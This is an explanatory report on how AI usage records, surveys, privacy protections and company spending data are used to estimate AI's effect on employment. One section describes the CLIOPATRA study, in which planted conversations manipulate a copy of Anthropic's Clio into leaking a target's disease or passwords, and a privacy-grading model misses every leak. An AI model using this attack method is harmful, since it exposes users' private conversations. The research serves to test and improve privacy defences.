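| Copilot applicability | −0.19 |
| Copilot applicability, reweighted | −0.11 |

Excluding the two reweighted scores, the largest estimate is 1.9 times the smallest. Besides the platform, the number of occupations covered varies between scores, so the number of survey records behind each estimate ranges from 8.6 million to 12.3 million.

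The estimated job loss also depends on how the score is calculated. Using simple shares of Claude chats, the estimate nearly doubled between the first and last releases of Anthropic's data. When Yin and Ogut used the same releases to calculate a version of observed exposure, the estimated loss fell from 0.11 to 0.08 points.

#### Opposite signs

Yin and Ogut calculated observed exposure separately for Claude's chat and API channels. Employment in more exposed occupations fell by 0.08 to 0.10 points when they used chat data, but rose by 0.02 to 0.06 points when they used API data. They attribute the reversal to the different users, since both channels share a company, a family of models and a classification method.

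The evidence for a real reversal is weak. None of the gains is statistically distinguishable from zero, and the simple shares of API traffic gave clear losses of about 0.15 points. The formula doesn't predict a reversal either. Its denominator is always positive, so the estimate can have the wrong sign only if λ is negative, meaning the API score falls as true exposure rises. That is unlikely because API traffic is concentrated in highly exposed occupations. The channels also differ in more than their users, since API records are single requests and chat records are whole conversations.

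#### Reweighting

Yin and Ogut divide each score by ψ to correct for the mix of users. This reduced the estimated job loss by 93% for observed exposure and by 42% for Copilot. They argue that the Copilot estimate fell less because Copilot's users are more like the workforce as a whole.

Dividing by ψ is a drastic correction. Applied to a simple share of conversations, it leaves nothing but the size of the occupation:

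conversation share ÷ (conversation share ÷ employment share) = employment share

Observed exposure and Copilot applicability contain more than conversation shares, so some information remains. But both count an activity once its use passes a threshold, so they don't rise in proportion to ψ, and dividing by it may overcorrect. After Yin and Ogut reweighted observed exposure, the most exposed occupations were customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all very large occupations. Customer service representatives rose 145 places, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's published ranking, where they were already second.

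Interpreting the smaller estimates as less biased is also a problem, because in Yin and Ogut's own model, an imperfect score on the common scale can only make the effect of AI look too small. A smaller estimate after reweighting would therefore mean the new score tracks true exposure less well.

Yin and Ogut's interpretation makes more sense if the original scores reflect something other than AI, although their model is built on the assumption that they don't. For example, if technology companies over-hired programmers during the pandemic and cut back after 2022, an analysis using a score dominated by programming would wrongly attribute those job losses to AI. Giving programmers less weight would reduce the error. Yin and Ogut report conflicting results from their checks for such problems. In one passage, they say that employment in more and less exposed occupations moved together before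 2022 for all seven scores tested, but in another they say that six of the ten scores fail this test.

### Testing the bounds

Yin and Ogut also use reweighting to set bounds on the true effect in an analysis of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of each occupation's growth from 2024 to 2034. Occupations with observed exposure one standard deviation higher have projected growth that is 0.70 percentage points lower, or 0.38 points lower after reweighting. Yin and Ogut conclude that the true figure lies between the two.

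This conclusion depends on an assumption about η, the error from an unrepresentative selection of tasks. Yin and Ogut assume that it pushes the estimate in the same direction as the error from the mix of users. They acknowledge that nobody can verify this with current data. However, the assumption would not give them the bounds they want even if it were true. The original estimate contains both errors, and reweighting removes only the one from the mix of users, as two invented cases show:

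| | Errors in the same direction | Errors in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| Error from selection of tasks | −0.18 | +0.12 |
| Reweighted estimate | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Error from mix of users | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| Original estimate | −0.70 | −0.70 |

Both cases produce exactly Yin and Ogut's estimates. When the errors run in the same direction, the true effect of −0.20 lies outside the bounds. The true effect lies inside only when the errors run in opposite directions and the task-selection error is no larger than the other. The range from 0.38 to 0.70 therefore shows how sensitive the result is to reweighting, but the true effect could lie outside it.

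Other sources give results far outside that range. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure is associated with growth that is 1.50 points lower using Copilot's score, 1.74 points higher using ChatGPT data, and 1.67 points higher using workers' own reports of AI use in the Real-Time Population Survey. These scores measure different things, so the results don't directly refute the bounds. The ChatGPT score is particularly crude because it has only five values for all occupations. In all these comparisons, growth is a government forecast, not an observed change in employment.

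Despite these problems, *Who Uses AI* makes a good case against relying on a single platform. Yin and Ogut simulated a $10 billion retraining fund that distributes money by exposure. When they weighted occupations by presence on the platform, 39% of the money went to occupations that would not count as exposed under workforce weights. They advise researchers to repeat each analysis with other platforms and with reweighted scores. That would at least show readers how much a result depends on the choice of data.

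### The task is not the job

Another gap affects ψ, which compares conversations about an occupation's tasks with the number of people who hold that job. The users in those conversations may hold a different job. Dana is a supervisor but may never mention that when asking Claude to draft a reply to a complaint, and Anthropic counts the conversation toward customer service.

Anthropic measured this gap by linking a survey to its usage records. It invited a random sample of Claude users to take the survey in April 2026 and analyzed up to 20 sessions per respondent from mid-May to early June. About 9,700 respondents remained after it dropped those with fewer than five sessions.

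Managers made up 23% of these respondents and hold 7% of American jobs, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Management is therefore underrepresented on Claude when measured by sessions (ψ = 4 ÷ 7 = 0.6) but overrepresented when measured by respondents (23 ÷ 7 = 3.3). Anthropic attributes the difference to managers using Claude for tasks other than management. The two measures agree for computer occupations, which made up about 30% of respondents and a similar share of use.

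The survey doesn't give a reliable count of Claude's users by occupation, because managers may have been more willing to answer and dropping infrequent users changes the mix. Women made up only 12% of the linked sample, while on ChatGPT, users with typically feminine names slightly outnumbered those with typically masculine names by June 2025.

Anthropic also asked survey respondents what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. Their answers were consistently higher than the observed exposure of their occupations. Anthropic suggests this is because the survey mostly reached people who use AI more than their colleagues, and because no worker does every task listed for an occupation. The two measures also differ because someone who thinks AI could write the monthly report but still writes it by hand raises the share reported in the survey but not observed exposure.

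OpenAI has more direct evidence on how often people use AI for tasks outside their occupation. Chin and Richmond (2026), in *Work at the Frontier*, analyzed more than 800,000 work messages from American users who had stated their role when signing up for a ChatGPT Business account. The messages came from the same people's individual accounts. Chin and Richmond matched each message to an O\*NET activity and compared it with the sender's occupation:

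| Type of activity | Share of work messages |
|---|---|
| Common to many occupations, such as writing emails | 61.5% |
| Typical of the sender's own occupation | 21.8% |
| Typical of another occupation | 16.8% |

Among messages about occupation-specific work, 43.5% concerned an occupation other than the sender's (16.8 out of 38.6). For customer-service workers, the share was 77%. Marketing and engineering tasks appeared most often in messages from people in other occupations. If a marketer asks ChatGPT to fix a web page, a task-based score increases engineers' measured exposure, whether or not any engineer uses AI.

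Chin and Richmond suggest that AI may be broadening jobs, but their data can't show a change. A marketer may have been fixing web pages for years without O\*NET listing that task. The percentages also depend on which activities count as common to many occupations, a category the researchers partly adjusted by hand. The study covers only eight groups of occupations and leaves out messages about specialized work in any other field, such as healthcare.

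Errors in matching conversations to tasks, such as labeling legal drafting as editing, add to the problem. *Who Uses AI* cites a comparison by Bick and colleagues in which the top 5% of tasks accounted for 57% of AI use in chat records but only 19% in workers' reports.

Records from employers' accounts can help because they may include job titles. Counts and colleagues used titles to group Microsoft 365 Copilot users by occupation, and found that editing text was a frequent use in every group. Grouping users this way shows what people in a given job ask Copilot to do, but it still leaves out non-users.

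### People who have left the records

Suppose some of the 30 agents who left Larkfield had been using ChatGPT to draft replies. Their work conversations stop when they leave, but OpenAI's records would look the same if the agents had switched to Claude or lost interest. Requests from Larkfield's new tool can also raise the measured exposure of customer service, but the logs don't show that 30 fewer people work there.

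Reweighting can't recover those workers, because it relies on the number of people still employed. Suppose customer service stays at 1% of a platform's conversations while its share of national employment falls from 2.0% to 1.7%. Its ψ rises from 0.50 to 0.59, as it also could if the remaining agents had started using AI more.

A survey linked to usage can also miss people who have stopped using the platform. In Anthropic's survey, the people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and their chances of finding a new job. They may have been enthusiasts to begin with, or they may already be benefiting from AI. But anyone who lost their job and stopped using Claude before mid-May would not be in the linked sample, so the result is weak evidence on whether delegating work puts jobs at risk.

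Yin and Ogut conclude that usage records are better evidence of how AI assists its users than of how it replaces workers. To estimate displacement, researchers would also need to know how much working time AI takes over, how productive that use is, and how employers change their hiring when tasks become cheaper. They recommend linking usage records to surveys that include non-users and to data on how workers divide their time. Even then, researchers would need employment records to find out whether Larkfield's former agents had moved to a competitor, changed occupation or stopped working.

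## How confidential records are opened, and how well the protections hold

Employment records and usage logs reveal private facts about people, so the governments and companies that hold them let researchers use them only under certain conditions. These conditions limit which questions researchers can answer, and some protect privacy less well than they appear to.

### Government records

Title 13 of the US Code forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that identifies a person or business, or to use its records for anything except statistics. An employee who discloses them risks five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Title 26 similarly protects tax records, some of which the IRS shares with the Bureau. States supply wage records to the Bureau's LEHD program under individual agreements, and a state can refuse to let an outside project use its data.

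An economist who wants to work with individual records applies to use a Federal Statistical Research Data Center, a secure facility usually at a university or a Federal Reserve Bank. The agencies responsible for the data must approve the project, and research on Census records must benefit the Bureau's own work. The economist passes a background check, swears a lifetime oath of secrecy, and works on government computers without being able to copy anything from them. Reviewers check each result before it leaves the center to make sure it isn't based on only a few people or firms, or mostly on one large firm. Approval can take many months, and AI products change quickly in that time.

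Published tables need protection too. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) count jobs, hires and separations using LEHD records. Before adding up the figures, the Bureau multiplies each employer's numbers by a secret factor that stays the same every quarter. If Larkfield's factor were 1.1, its original 200 agents would add 220 jobs to the tables, and the 170 it had later would add 187. Both totals would be wrong, but they would still show the true 15% fall. The Bureau also leaves a cell blank if it covers too few workers or employers.

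Denmark makes it much easier to link records. Every resident has a personal number that appears in tax, employment and education files. Statistics Denmark replaces it with a code, so researchers at approved institutions can follow the same person across files without learning the person's name. They log in to the agency's servers from their own offices and may take out only aggregated results. Chatterji and colleagues cite work by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who used this system to study surveys of chatbot use alongside job records. They also cite an American precedent, a study that combined Facebook friendships and IRS records only by zip code.

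Even with names removed, a person's age, town, employer and salary could easily single them out in the Danish records. The system therefore relies on controlling who sees the records and what they take away.

### Research inside AI companies

AI companies have no equivalent of the federal research centers. Most studies of their usage logs come from their own staff, sometimes with university economists as coauthors.

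*Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a more open arrangement, piloted that year with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations. Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights, returned only clusters and counts. Anthropic could object to the write-ups on grounds of privacy, misuse, confidential business information or accuracy, but otherwise had no say over the findings.

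Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that staff read every cluster before releasing it. They removed or altered less than 5% of the clusters in each study, because those clusters described ways around Claude's safeguards. Errors were hard to catch because the privacy rules prevented anyone from comparing a cluster with the conversations behind it. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude data. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had distorted them.

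The pilot excluded business and API customers, whose records contain the most automation. Anthropic paid for the analysis and chose groups it already knew. In August it reported that the work had been slow and expensive, and it had not decided whether it could run such studies on a larger scale.

### OpenAI's clean room

A clean room lets two organizations combine data without showing each other their records. Chatterji and colleagues used one to compare ChatGPT use across occupations, in five steps:

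1. A vendor collected publicly available information on the occupation, industry, seniority, employer size and education of about 130,000 ChatGPT users.
2. The researchers wrote a program to compare this information with the categories of the users' messages. A committee of six coauthors had to approve it.
3. The vendor reviewed the program and rejected any that would report on a group of fewer than 100 users.
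4. The approved program ran inside the clean room, where neither side could view or export the other's records.
5. The researchers received the aggregated results, and the vendor deleted its data when the study ended.

If the sample contained 99 anesthesiologists, the clean room would either withhold their results or report them as part of a larger group, such as medical professionals. Deleting the data removed a lasting privacy risk, but it also prevents researchers from checking later whether those 130,000 people kept their jobs.

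### Rules of thumb

Removing names, setting a minimum group size and having a model check the output are all rules of thumb. They reduce the risks their designers expected, but they don't put a limit on what someone could learn.

Suppose a clean room reports that 60 of 101 architects asked ChatGPT for legal advice. A second query leaves out one town, which has a single architect, and reports 59 of 100. Both groups meet the minimum size of 100, but subtracting one result from the other reveals that the architect in that town asked for legal advice. A careful reviewer might notice the overlap between the queries, but the minimum alone doesn't prevent the leak.

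Readers can also work out hidden categories from totals. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The one remaining conversation must show high frustration, even if Anthropic hides that category. Anthropic considers this a privacy violation only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, small group or organization.

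### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change a published result, whatever else an attacker knows. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use the standard definition. Take two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. A procedure M satisfies differential privacy if, for every set of possible results E,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

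Pr means probability. ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values giving more privacy. δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails, and it is zero in the example below.

With an ε of 1, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. If someone thought there was a 10% chance that Dana, the Larkfield supervisor, was in the data, the published result could raise that estimate to at most 23%.

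The usual way to protect a count is to add a random whole number to it. For ε = 1, a common method adds zero 46% of the time, +1 or −1 with a probability of 17% each, and numbers further from zero less often. The added number is between −3 and +3 about 97% of the time. If the true count is 40, the chance of publishing 42 is 6.3%. Without Dana, the true count would be 39, and the chance of publishing 42 would be 2.3%. The first chance is 2.7 times the second, which is the limit for ε = 1.

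The same noise has very different effects on small and large cells:

| | Cell of 40 | Cell of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Published count, 97% of the time | 37 to 43 | 39,997 to 40,003 |
| An error of 3, as a share of the count | 7.5% | 0.0075% |
| Typical error if 20 monthly counts share an ε of 1 | 28, or 71% | 28, or 0.07% |

The last row matters most for studying jobs over time. A person who stays in the same occupation appears in every monthly count, so each release reveals a little more about them, and the ε values of the releases add up. Keeping the total at 1 over 20 months leaves 0.05 for each month. The noise then hides almost any change in the cell of 40, while the cell of 40,000 remains accurate.

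### Attacks on conversation summaries

Clio's protections are rules of thumb. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz tested whether an outsider could defeat them by planting conversations that influence how Clio groups and summarizes another user's. They attacked their own copy of Clio, built from Anthropic's published prompts, not the live system.

The targets were 100 invented medical conversations, each added to 1,000 real chats from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to find out which of 47 diseases the person had. An AI model that guessed from those facts without seeing any summaries was right 22% of the time. The table gives results for copies of Clio built with four families of models. In the cautious version of the attack, the attacker answered only when a summary appeared to reveal the disease.

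| Models used | Correct when always answering | Answered when cautious | Correct among cautious answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The cautious results are more worrying. With Claude models, the attack worked on only about one target in six, but the attacker could tell when it had worked. In a separate test with invented coding requests, the attack recovered passwords that let programs use online services in 56% of cases. Each request had told the AI to keep the password unchanged, which probably made the passwords easier to recover.

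Clio's last safeguard is a model that grades summaries for privacy. Annamalai and colleagues left it out of their main test, then tried it on 163 summaries that had revealed a disease. It flagged none of them and gave more than half of them its top privacy score, often because they contained no names or locations. But an acquaintance who already knows someone's age, gender and symptoms can identify them without a name.

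The attack succeeded much less often on larger datasets. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the cautious version succeeded on 26% of targets among 1,000 chats with Claude models, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic's real samples are often larger still, and the Economic Index's minimum of 500 conversations per cluster is ten times the test's minimum.

#### Anthropic's reply

Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem to Anthropic, which acknowledged the general risk but questioned whether the attack was feasible. In its later appendix, Anthropic called such attacks possible but "far out of proportion to the reward". It publishes a study's dates only after the study, and the planted conversations would have to be picked in random sampling and pass reviews by software and people.

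Sampling is the best part of this defense. If Anthropic sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker who needed 500 planted conversations in the sample would have to submit about 500,000. The target's own conversation would still have only one chance in 1,000 of being sampled.

Anthropic also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from the pilot's published clusters. Over two weeks, they identified no one, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source program. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. The audit is good evidence about the data Anthropic released, but it didn't test planted conversations, because the specialists received the clusters after sampling had finished.

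Annamalai and colleagues argue that opening Clio to outside researchers makes the attack more realistic, because a researcher or an acquaintance could know a study's design in advance. In its appendix, Anthropic considers outsiders who plant conversations and researchers who misuse a study, but treats them as separate threats. The risk to an ordinary user is probably small, but it depends on how hard the attack is in practice, and Anthropic can't quantify that difficulty.

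#### Quoted text

A summary can also leak private text without an attack, by quoting a conversation. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested this with 3,000 artificial conversations, about 60% of which contained made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable text. When summaries quoted sample conversations, planted text appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained it. But only 51 of the 1,835 planted items leaked, because each summary quoted very little.

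Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and ran a program to remove contact details, which eliminated the leaks. This is only limited reassurance, because the program searched for the same patterns Mehta had planted. It could easily miss a description such as "the only dentist on the island". Mehta didn't test Clio, whose prompts forbid personal details and proper nouns.

### Urania and its loss of accuracy

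Liu and colleagues at Google designed Urania to summarize conversations with differential privacy. It groups conversations by meaning, as Clio does, but adds noise when it places the centers of the groups. It also adds noise to each group's size and skips groups that then appear too small. A model chooses up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the summary from only the most common keywords, without seeing any conversations, so it can't leak their text.

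Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on public chats and measured the share of the simplified version's topics that Urania also found. The ε in the table is the total for all of Urania's steps, including 1 for choosing the list of keywords.

| Total ε | Topics found | Groups of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 91% | — |
| 17 | 72% | about 3,700 |
| 14 | 46% | about 3,300 |
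| 8 | 27% | — |
| 5 | 8% | about 300 |

An ε of 5 is still fairly weak protection, since it allows a result to be up to 148 times as likely with a conversation as without it. Even with protection this weak, Urania missed 92% of the topics. An AI judge preferred Urania's summaries to the simplified version's in 62–70% of comparisons, but this means little because both sets of summaries averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored them separately.

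The guarantee also covers only a single conversation. If Dana had ten conversations in the data, the ε for all of them together would be about ten times as high.

*CLIOPATRA* includes a test of Urania with much weaker settings. On the copies built with Claude models, the cautious attacker's answers were right 48% of the time at an ε of 25 and 65% at an ε of 50, compared with 100% against Clio. The noise helped, but the formal guarantee at those settings is almost meaningless, because e²⁵ is about 72 billion. Kairouz co-wrote both papers and works at Google, which competes with Anthropic. The results still support the case for formal guarantees, but they also show why a company might hesitate to use Urania for economic research.

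### What disappears first

All these protections reduce accuracy more for small groups than for large ones. OpenAI's minimum of 100 users was 0.08% of its clean-room sample. If that sample had been representative of the roughly 160 million American workers, the minimum would have excluded any occupation with fewer than about 123,000 workers. Dividing the results by age or state would have excluded many more.

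The same thing happens to topics. Mehta's protections cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32, yet those 32 still contained 93% of the planted items. Anyone studying an unusual or new use of AI would be especially likely to find nothing.

In small places, published statistics can disclose confidential information about even large employers. If Larkfield were the only support firm in its county, a table of support jobs there would reveal its headcount. A statistical agency would have to blur that figure or leave it out, even though it covers 200 people.

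Minimum sizes can also hide the losses researchers are looking for. Suppose a table leaves out occupations with fewer than 100 workers, and one occupation shrinks from 110 to 94. The next edition shows a blank instead of a 15% fall, and an average of the remaining occupations would understate the decline.

### Who decides on access

Companies largely decide what to publish about their users, and no federal law requires an AI company to open its usage logs to economists. The two main remedies legislators have proposed would ask employers to report AI's effects on their staff and AI companies to share usage data.

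#### Reports from employers

Three states already require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). New York's legislature has passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act, that would require private employers to report how AI affects their workforce and business practices. Its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in late August (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026).

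A federal bill, S. 3108, would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report quarterly on layoffs, hires, retraining and unfilled positions related to AI, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to require reports regarding artificial intelligence-related job impacts*. Counting unfilled positions is a good idea because it could help identify firms like Larkfield that shrank without layoffs. The Labor Secretary would also have to issue regulations extending the requirement to some privately held companies.

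The main objection to all these rules is that they rely on employers to judge whether AI caused a change. Employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, according to a tally by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Giella reports. An employer can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or not mention AI to avoid bad publicity. *Getting AI's Workforce Impact Right Starts With Better Data*, from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, adds that company reports miss tools that workers adopt on their own, and recommends surveying workers as well.

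#### Usage data from AI companies

The *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill, deals with usage records directly, but participation would be voluntary. AI companies and their business customers could send the Labor Department totals by type of task, place and age group, and the department would publish them. FedScoop reports that Senators Mark Warner and Ted Budd introduced it as a bipartisan bill. Beech still described it as a proposal in late August. Like S. 3108, it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

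The bill protects companies as well as users. It bars companies from submitting trade secrets or anything their contracts keep confidential, and forbids federal agencies from holding a company's refusal against it. These terms may encourage companies to join, but they could also exclude much of the business use that matters most for jobs. The department would also have to hide which company supplied which figures, so researchers could not correct for each platform's mix of users. That would be a serious loss because Claude and ChatGPT differ so much.

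Other proposals rely more on government data. FAI's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) describes a directive attached to the 2026 federal budget that called on the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track jobs lost and created because of AI. The AI DATA Act, described in June by the Office of Senator Young (2026), would add AI questions to federal surveys and require a report combining federal datasets every year for ten years. This approach would be easier to enforce than company reporting, but survey answers can't replace usage logs.

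The think tank ARI (2025) proposes secure, lasting partnerships between statistical agencies and companies. Goldschlag's plan to match companies' lists of AI buyers with Census records would fit that model, but the companies would first have to share those lists, and the Workforce Transparency Act would not require them to.

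## What company spending shows about AI purchases and headcount

Goldschlag's plan to match AI buyers with Census records requires a list of businesses that buy AI. Payment companies and banks already have such lists for their customers, because firms pay for AI by card, invoice or bank transfer. Economists use these payments to measure adoption without a survey, and some have linked them to data on each firm's workers.

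### From a payment to an adoption rate

Suppose Larkfield pays $600 a month for its AI tool with a Ramp card. Ramp's software uses the merchant's name and the individual lines of the receipt or bill to identify the purchase as AI. The name is enough if the merchant is Anthropic, but a payment to Google could be for advertising, storage or an AI model. Ramp counts a business as an adopter in each month that it pays any amount for AI.

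JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) uses transactions from Chase business accounts. The bank's researchers listed providers that depend on AI or have invested substantially in it, and identified more than 500 AI tools. They counted every payment to a listed provider as a payment for AI, which could include some purchases that have little to do with AI. A business counts as an adopter once it has made one such payment, even if it canceled after a month.

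Usage fees track AI use more closely than subscriptions do, because they rise with every request, while a subscription costs the same whether an employee opens the chatbot once a month or uses it all day. Ramp has tracked subscriptions, coding agents, and tokens and APIs separately since it revised its index in June 2026, according to its *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* Usage fees are also spreading to AI features inside ordinary software. Products billed by usage now account for 36% of Ramp customers' spending on features that vendors charge for separately, up from 24% a year earlier, TechInformed reports.

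To compare firms of different sizes, Ramp divides AI spending by the number of employees. Larkfield's $600 comes to $3 for each of its 200 agents. The same bill at a 20-person start-up would be $30 per employee.

### Two very different rates

Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 American businesses, and JPMorganChase's study covers 4.6 million small ones that operated at some point from 2019 to 2025.

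| | Ramp | JPMorganChase |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as adoption | Any AI payment this month | Any AI payment so far |
| All businesses, December 2025 | 46.6% | 17.7% |
| Latest figure | 56.8% (October 2026) | 17.7% (December 2025) |
| Information sector | 79.9% (September 2026) | 39.3% (2025) |
| Construction | 43.2% (September 2026) | 8.9% (2025) |

The October figure comes from *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). It is not strictly comparable with the 46.6% because of the June revision, but most of the increase is probably real. In the revised series, adoption rose by 12.1 percentage points in the year to September.

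JPMorganChase's definition is broader, since a business never stops being an adopter, yet its rate is much lower. The main reason is probably that the two companies have different customers. Most of the businesses in the Chase data have no employees, and only 15.3% of those had ever paid for AI, compared with 26.1% of employers. Even the employers' rate is far below the 50.0% that Ramp reports for its small business customers in September 2026, and growth over the nine months between the two figures can't explain the whole gap. Differences in industry can't explain it either, because Ramp's construction firms are almost five times as likely to be adopters as Chase's. Firms that choose Ramp's expense software may be keener on new software than others of the same size and industry.

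JPMorganChase notes that its 17.7% is close to the Census Bureau's rate of about 18% at the end of 2025. The match is largely a coincidence, because the Census Bureau surveys only employers and asks about the previous two weeks. The nearest equivalent in the Chase data is the 26.1% of employers that had ever paid for AI, which includes firms that had stopped paying.

Payment records also miss a lot of AI use. Neither source includes free tools, and Ramp acknowledges that it misses employees who use personal accounts for work. An owner who buys ChatGPT with a personal credit card would not appear as an adopter in the Chase data. AI bundled into other software is hard to find. Ramp found that only 4.3% of its customers paid for Google's AI in December 2025, but many others could use Gemini, Google's AI model, at no extra charge through their office software.

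These omissions make both rates too low as measures of use, so they can't explain why Ramp's rate is so far above the official one. Ramp's mix of customers is one reason. Another may be that Ramp counts a firm as an adopter if it has a single $20 subscription. A manager who didn't know about the subscription, or thought it too minor to mention, would answer "no" to the Census Bureau.

### Dollars are not hours of use

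AI spending is uneven. In October 2026 the median firm paying for AI spent $16.32 per employee, while the median firm in the top 1% spent about $10,200. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and most of those businesses are venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services. A change in total spending can therefore reflect the decisions of very few companies.

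Median spending can also fall while existing customers spend more. JPMorganChase found that median monthly spending per business fell from about $80 in 2022 to $30 in 2025. Over a longer period, the businesses that had started paying in 2019 raised their spending from about $50 to $90. The overall median fell because so many new customers bought subscriptions costing $20 to $30.

Spending data can also understate growth in AI use when prices fall. Between late September and late October 2026, users of Ramp's token-tracking product spent 8.9% more on tokens but used 37.1% more of them, so the price per token fell by about a fifth (1.089 ÷ 1.371 = 0.79).

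Spending records still contain some clues about how firms use AI. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (2026), Ramp's economists found that businesses use far fewer tokens at weekends, and concluded that people still direct most of the work. This is weaker evidence than the title suggests, because a program that processes invoices without supervision would also use fewer tokens on Sunday if the invoices arrive during the working week.

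Ramp also began tracking spending by department in November. Engineering made up 72% of the spending it could classify in October. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because firms were installing chatbots like Larkfield's. With spending so concentrated, a few large buyers could have produced most of that increase.

### Freelancers and AI models

Freelancers don't appear on the payrolls of the firms that hire them, so payment records are one of the few ways to see whether AI is replacing them. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses Ramp's records to compare what firms paid online labor marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, with what they paid the leading AI model providers.

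The study is a difference-in-differences analysis of quarterly spending from mid-2021 to the third quarter of 2025. Stevens ranked firms by the share of their spending that went to the marketplaces before the release of ChatGPT, then compared the top and bottom quartiles. (The paper dates the release to October 2022 instead of November, which makes no difference to quarterly data.) By the end of the period, AI providers' share of spending had risen by 0.8 percentage points more in the top quartile than in the bottom. Spending on freelancers had fallen significantly.

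Among the firms that had relied most on freelancers, AI spending rose by about three cents for each dollar that freelance spending fell. Stevens takes this as evidence that AI does some outsourced work at a small fraction of the cost.

Three cents is the cost of replacing a dollar of freelance work only if AI caused the whole decline in freelance spending and the firms still got the same work done. If a firm spent $300 on AI and cut freelance spending by $10,000, but AI caused only $3,000 of that cut, the cost would be ten cents per dollar replaced. It would be higher still if employees now do the freelancers' work with a chatbot, because the calculation leaves out their wages.

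Some decline in freelance spending was also likely without AI. Firms in the top quarter may have included many with a large but temporary project, while firms in the bottom quarter had little freelance spending to cut. This doesn't explain why the top quarter also bought more AI, which is the study's best evidence for substitution. But firms comfortable hiring online may also be quick to try other online services.

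### Headcount at firms that pay for AI

In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked Ramp's payment records to monthly headcounts from Revelio Labs, which compiles career histories from public online profiles. They matched the records by the firms' web domains and obtained a sample of 21,559 American firms, with data from January 2021 to February 2026.

Their definition of adoption is stricter than the index's. A firm adopts AI in the first of three consecutive months in which it spends at least $100 a month on it. They then measure intensity over those three months:

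intensity = AI spending over three months ÷ (3 × headcount in the month before adoption)

The top third of adopters by this measure count as heavy adopters and the rest as light adopters. Larkfield, at $3 per employee, would be close to the average light adopter.

| | Never adopted | Light adopters | Heavy adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount | 104 | 193 | 27 |
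| Median headcount growth over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Average monthly AI spending per employee | — | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Estimated change in headcount after adoption | — | −0.6% (not significant) | +10.2% |
| Estimated change in entry-level headcount | — | −1.7% (not significant) | +12.0% |

Adopters as a whole were larger than other firms, but the heavy adopters were much smaller. The definition of an adopter partly explains this. A firm with five employees must spend at least $20 per employee to qualify, while a firm with 200 needs to spend only 50 cents per employee.

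The 10.2% is an average over the months since adoption, up to two years, and the early months count for more because more firms have reached them. The estimated gap between heavy adopters and comparison firms was 2% after three months, 21% after a year and 57% after two years, although the last figure is very uncertain.

### Whether AI caused the growth

Kharazian and colleagues compare heavy adopters with firms that became heavy adopters later, using the months before those later firms adopted. They do the same for light adopters, and adjust only for sector. They don't use firms that never adopted as the comparison group because adopters were already growing faster, which would make the results misleading.

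This is a much better comparison, but the two groups of heavy adopters already differed significantly in headcount in three of the eleven months tested before adoption. Chance alone would produce a significant difference in about one month in twenty. In the information sector, none of the eleven months showed a significant difference and heavy adopters still grew by 13.4%, which is the best evidence that AI contributed to the growth. No other sector had a significant gain.

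Even if companies' histories matched perfectly, something else could still cause both AI adoption and hiring at the same time. Suppose two start-ups grow at the same rate until one raises $10 million, buys AI subscriptions the next month, and spends the next two years hiring. The other raises money and buys AI a year later. The method would wrongly attribute to AI the hiring that the new money paid for.

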